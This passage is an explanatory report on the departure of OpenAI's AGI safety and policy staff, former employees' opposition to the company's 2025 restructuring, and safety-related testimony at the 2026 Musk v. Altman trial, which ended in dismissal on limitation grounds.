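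The other explanation is that OpenAI was growing fast and reorganising, and long-serving staff thought they could be more useful elsewhere. Obsolete reports that the company grew from 770 employees to about 1,700 in roughly a year. Meyer writes that Brundage's job shrank as OpenAI hired senior people with government and political experience, which Silicon Valley calls "getting layered". Adler recalled that new staff once heard that OpenAI was "not just a research lab" but also had a product business. At a later safety off-site, a speaker said it was "not just a product company" but also a research lab. Of the 60 or 70 people there, about four had joined before the product business existed.

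Brundage's post mostly supports this second reading. He argued that policy research belongs outside a company more often than technical safety work does, because outsiders have less of a conflict of interest. OpenAI's spokesperson agreed that independent research would let him "have an impact on a wider scale". OpenAI also offered him money with no right to review his work, which would be odd if it wanted to silence him, although accepting the money could have made him less free.

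Ordinary turnover probably doesn't explain all the departures. Obsolete checked four papers that Brundage had co-written in 2019 and 2020 and found that only five of the 29 authors then at OpenAI were still there, a loss of roughly 30% a year over about five years. Kokotajlo's estimate implies that OpenAI lost 47% of its AGI safety staff in well under a year. The comparison is crude, since the 29 may include duplicates and do include founders of the rival company Anthropic, but it suggests that AGI safety staff were leaving unusually quickly even for OpenAI.

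None of the four people who left wrote that OpenAI had pushed them out. Their notes are more consistent with OpenAI reorganising around its products, allowing a group of people who often questioned it to leave, and not replacing them. The effect on OpenAI's ability to hear criticism may be much the same as if it had forced them out.

Economic research continued under Chatterji. In 2025 another researcher left and accused OpenAI of silencing research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. A spokesperson replied that the company had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji. Other projects went to the Mission Alignment team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company broke up that team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere. Achiam became OpenAI's "chief futurist".

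## Former policy staff in the fight over OpenAI's structure, 2025 and 2026

In December 2024, about a month after Campbell left, OpenAI announced a plan to restructure. Its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors balance shareholders' profits against a stated social purpose, and would run the business. The nonprofit would give up control, keep a stake, and pay for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

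Several former employees objected. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that Brundage warned of the nonprofit gradually losing control, and that Leike wrote, "Not what I signed up for when I joined OpenAI."

Opponents could try to stop the plan in court or through state attorneys general. Musk was already suing OpenAI in federal court in California. OpenAI also needed the approval of Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, who oversees charitable assets there, and Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated. Krueger tried both approaches within two weeks, and Campbell joined her in the court effort.

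### The brief that the judge refused

On 11 April 2025, twelve former employees asked the court's permission to file an amicus brief, in which people outside a case offer the court their view. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the request for them. Krueger, Campbell, Adler, Ngo and Kokotajlo signed, and most of the twelve had worked in AI safety, alignment or policy, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). Brundage and Leike did not sign.

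The twelve wrote that the nonprofit's control was a critical condition of their working at OpenAI. They said the company had cited that control to recruit people who worried about safety, some of whom turned down Google or Anthropic. They also pointed to Altman's May 2023 testimony, when he assured the US Senate that the nonprofit was in control and that its main beneficiary was humanity.

Their best argument concerned the Charter's promise that OpenAI will stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. Keeping this promise would probably cost investors a lot of money, but a nonprofit board could keep it anyway because its duty is to the mission. The signers argued that if shareholders controlled the business, they would have every reason to "race ahead to catch up", perhaps cutting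 corners on safety, so nobody could rely on the promise any longer.

One signer, Todor Markov, went much further in a separate declaration, calling Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff about the exit agreements. He described the Charter as a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic people without restraining the company. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, so his account calls for some caution. But he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if Musk won. He also wrote on X that the brief had "nothing to do with Elon Musk".

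OpenAI replied that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same. It noted that Anthropic and xAI, Musk's AI company, were public benefit corporations too. This hardly answered the brief, because the signers objected that the nonprofit would no longer be in charge, not that it would disappear.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief. In a footnote to her order on the defendants' motions to dismiss, she wrote that it "contains factual assertions" and did not help her understand the legal issues. On a motion to dismiss, the court decides whether the plaintiff would have a valid claim if everything he alleges were true, so it does not normally weigh evidence. The brief was largely about evidence, such as who had promised what to OpenAI's staff.

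The judge had earlier accepted a brief from Encode, an advocacy group that also wanted the nonprofit to keep control. Encode's brief was mostly about the public interest, which she had to consider because she was then deciding whether to block the restructuring while the case went on. Her refusal of the former employees' brief therefore tells us little about whether they were right. Musk's lawyers could still present facts like those in their brief by calling the signers as witnesses, and a year later they called Campbell.

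### The letter to the attorneys general

On 23 April 2025, Krueger signed Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from a group of the same name asking Bonta and Jennings to stop the restructuring. The signatories include ten former OpenAI employees, law professors, the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and several campaign groups. Adler, Kokotajlo and Girish Sastry signed both the letter and the brief, but Campbell did not sign the letter.

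The signatories argued that OpenAI had promised to meet a stricter standard than an ordinary commercial company, had benefited from the promise and should have to keep it. They did not claim that a commercial company could never build AGI responsibly. Much of the letter is about who could enforce OpenAI's promise. Under the existing structure, the directors owed a duty to the public, and the attorneys general could go to court if the directors neglected it. Under the plan, the directors would have to consider shareholders' financial interests. Only shareholders could sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, and they would tend to sue for more profit.

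Some other critics of the plan wanted the nonprofit to get a fair price for what it gave up. The letter argued that no price would be adequate, because money could no longer buy comparable influence over AGI. It compared the plan to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works.

OpenAI had a serious argument for restructuring. It needed enormous sums, its competitors could offer investors and staff ordinary shares, and recent investors had demanded a simpler structure. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to receive all of a $40 billion funding round. The signatories replied that investors had complained about the cap on their profits, and that OpenAI had never explained why removing the cap meant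 removing the nonprofit's control too.

The signatories also wanted the nonprofit's board to have its own staff and budget, regular reports on anything that might conflict with the mission, and prompt, detailed answers from management. These measures would have addressed the old board's complaint in 2023 that it could not supervise a chief executive it did not trust to keep it informed. They also resemble what Krueger asked for when she resigned, though she was one of dozens of signatories and may not have written any of the demands.

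An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the nonprofit "will be strengthened" and would grow with the business, and added that some of "these former employees" now worked at Anthropic. That was true of Markov, who had signed only the brief. The group pointed out that none of the former OpenAI employees who signed the letter worked at Anthropic.

### What the nonprofit kept

Later in 2025, OpenAI gave up its plan to remove the nonprofit from control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Jennings had opened her review in October 2024, six months before the brief and the letter, and her announcement mentions neither. The former employees may have strengthened her position, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

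OpenAI completed a revised restructuring on 28 October 2025. Bret Taylor, who chairs its board, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit "remains in control" and held a stake worth about $130 billion. The for-profit arm still became a public benefit corporation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also describes the nonprofit as retaining control. OpenAI therefore simplified its structure without removing the nonprofit, much as the letter had argued it could.

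The nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Kolter, cannot sit on the corporation's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

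In a November update, Not for Private Gain compared the result with both the old structure and the abandoned plan. The main differences are as follows:

| | Before | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Direct control of management | None | Control of safety and security decisions, and the power to choose directors |
| Oversight by the attorneys general | Yes, through the nonprofit | None | Over the nonprofit's remaining powers and 20 conditions that OpenAI accepted |

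According to the same comparison, the nonprofit does not have exclusive power to remove directors. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* slightly overstates the Delaware terms by describing the nonprofit as having the sole power to appoint and remove them.

Transformer also noted that the two boards had almost the same members. Boards with the same members will seldom overrule each other. OpenAI promised that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, would not serve on the corporation's board, but this helps only a little. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 looks like an exception, although it lasted only five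 days.

In practice, much will depend on what OpenAI treats as a safety or security issue. Releasing a powerful model surely qualifies, but closing a team like AGI Readiness might not, and the directors could then take shareholders' interests into account. Not for Private Gain (2026), which reviewed the 20 conditions in September, still rated the mission-only rule the most important.

### Campbell testifies

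Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers not to bring up AI's dangers to humanity. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The work of OpenAI's safety staff was relevant only as evidence of whether the company had kept to its mission.

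Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness on 7 May. According to the Mendocino Voice, she said her team's task was to think about the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. The team was especially worried about a few companies gaining control of a disproportionate share of the world's AI capability. She said OpenAI became less focused on research and more focused on commercial products during her years there.

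She also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return in 2023 lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. In her farewell note she had mentioned unsettling "shifts" without naming any, and the new board was apparently one of them. OpenAI partly remedied this in August 2024, about three months before she left, when Kolter, who researches AI safety, became a director.

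When OpenAI dissolved AGI Readiness, it let the team's members look for other jobs in the company. About half left instead, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. Campbell said she left because she saw no role there for her kind of work, the same reason she gave in her farewell note. According to The Mendocino Voice, she added that OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission if nobody did that work.

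The half of the team who left are better evidence than Campbell's own departure, because they show that she was not unusual in finding the alternatives unattractive. But the team was small, Brundage's exit may have influenced the others, and the reports do not include their reasons. Business Insider wrote in its heading that Campbell quit "over safety", a broader reason than the one she gave.

Two details in the press coverage are wrong. Business Insider reported that OpenAI had two long-term safety teams when Campbell arrived and that she was on the one preparing the world for superhuman AI. But she joined in 2021 to work on safety policies for the API, and Superalignment did not exist until 2023. The Mendocino Voice reported that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband Superalignment along with her own team, but OpenAI had dissolved Superalignment in May of that year.

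Other parts of Campbell's evidence helped OpenAI. She had signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return, which is in tension with her testimony against the company he leads. She said she believed at the time that his return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart. She feared that its staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. So she did not sign out of confidence in Altman, and the same may be true of other employees who signed.

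She also said that xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. That was awkward for Musk, who owned xAI and was presenting himself as the defender of OpenAI's mission. Her remark is consistent with her criticism of OpenAI, which could be neglecting its mission and still be more careful than a competitor that never adopted that mission.

During cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI takes enormous computing power of the kind Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". This was probably her most debatable answer. Much of her policy research needed little computing power, but the Charter says OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI to be effective, and staying there is very expensive.

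### Two disputes about safety reviews

The jury also heard complaints that new models had not gone through the Deployment Safety Board, the internal body meant to review OpenAI's models before release. The complaints concerned two separate episodes.

Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip the board. Dupré reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, also testified that he had wrongly cited the lawyers when he claimed that the model needed no review. Both gave their evidence in recorded depositions.

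The other episode concerned Microsoft, which used a version of GPT-4 in India before the board had reviewed it. The complaint is that OpenAI's largest investor bypassed the review. Business Insider conflates the two episodes by placing the launch of GPT-4 Turbo in India, although it separately mentions a question in court about Microsoft testing GPT-4 without a review.

Neither dispute depends on whether the model was dangerous. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and Musk's paid expert on nonprofits, testified that a board could not accept a chief executive skipping a review and misleading people about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer assumed that Musk's lawyers could prove the facts. His reasoning is still persuasive, since a company can't know that a model is safe enough to skip the review until somebody has checked. Altman told the jury, "I was not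 trying to deceive the Board," and spoke of "misunderstandings".

### OpenAI's defence and the verdict

Kolter gave the most direct answer to Campbell. "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety," he testified on 12 May, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He estimated that 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, in teams that build guardrails, prepare for severe risks, set policy for model behavior and investigate misuse. The teams also train models to respond safely and monitor how people use them after release.

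Kolter and Campbell could both be right. Most of the work he described concerns models that OpenAI is building or has already released, whereas Campbell's complaint was about research on AGI and its effects on society. A company can employ 200 people to work on the safety of its models and still close the teams that did that research. Kolter is a director defending his own company, but he also chairs the committee that can stop a release, so he should know a good deal about how OpenAI's safety teams work.

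Josh Achiam, whose Mission Alignment team had been due to inherit some of Brundage's projects, also testified for OpenAI. He recalled a 2018 staff meeting at which Musk, who was leaving OpenAI, seemed to want to race towards AGI. Achiam told him this was unsafe, and Musk called him a "jackass". Like Campbell's remark about xAI, the story made Musk a less convincing champion of safety. Achiam acknowledged holding a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million.

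OpenAI's lawyers also argued that the for-profit arm had served the charity well. By the time of the trial, the nonprofit's stake was worth roughly $200 billion, and one of the lawyers asked Schizer whether a lack of money kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer replied that it could have had more. The exchange did not address the open letter's objection that no amount of money could replace control.

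On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The limitation periods for his claims were two to three years. The jury's verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The jury did not have to accept or reject Campbell's testimony about the company's safety work, so the verdict does not show whether the former staff were right.

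Brundage now leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of the leading AI developers. He, Krueger and their co-authors had recommended similar audits in 2020.
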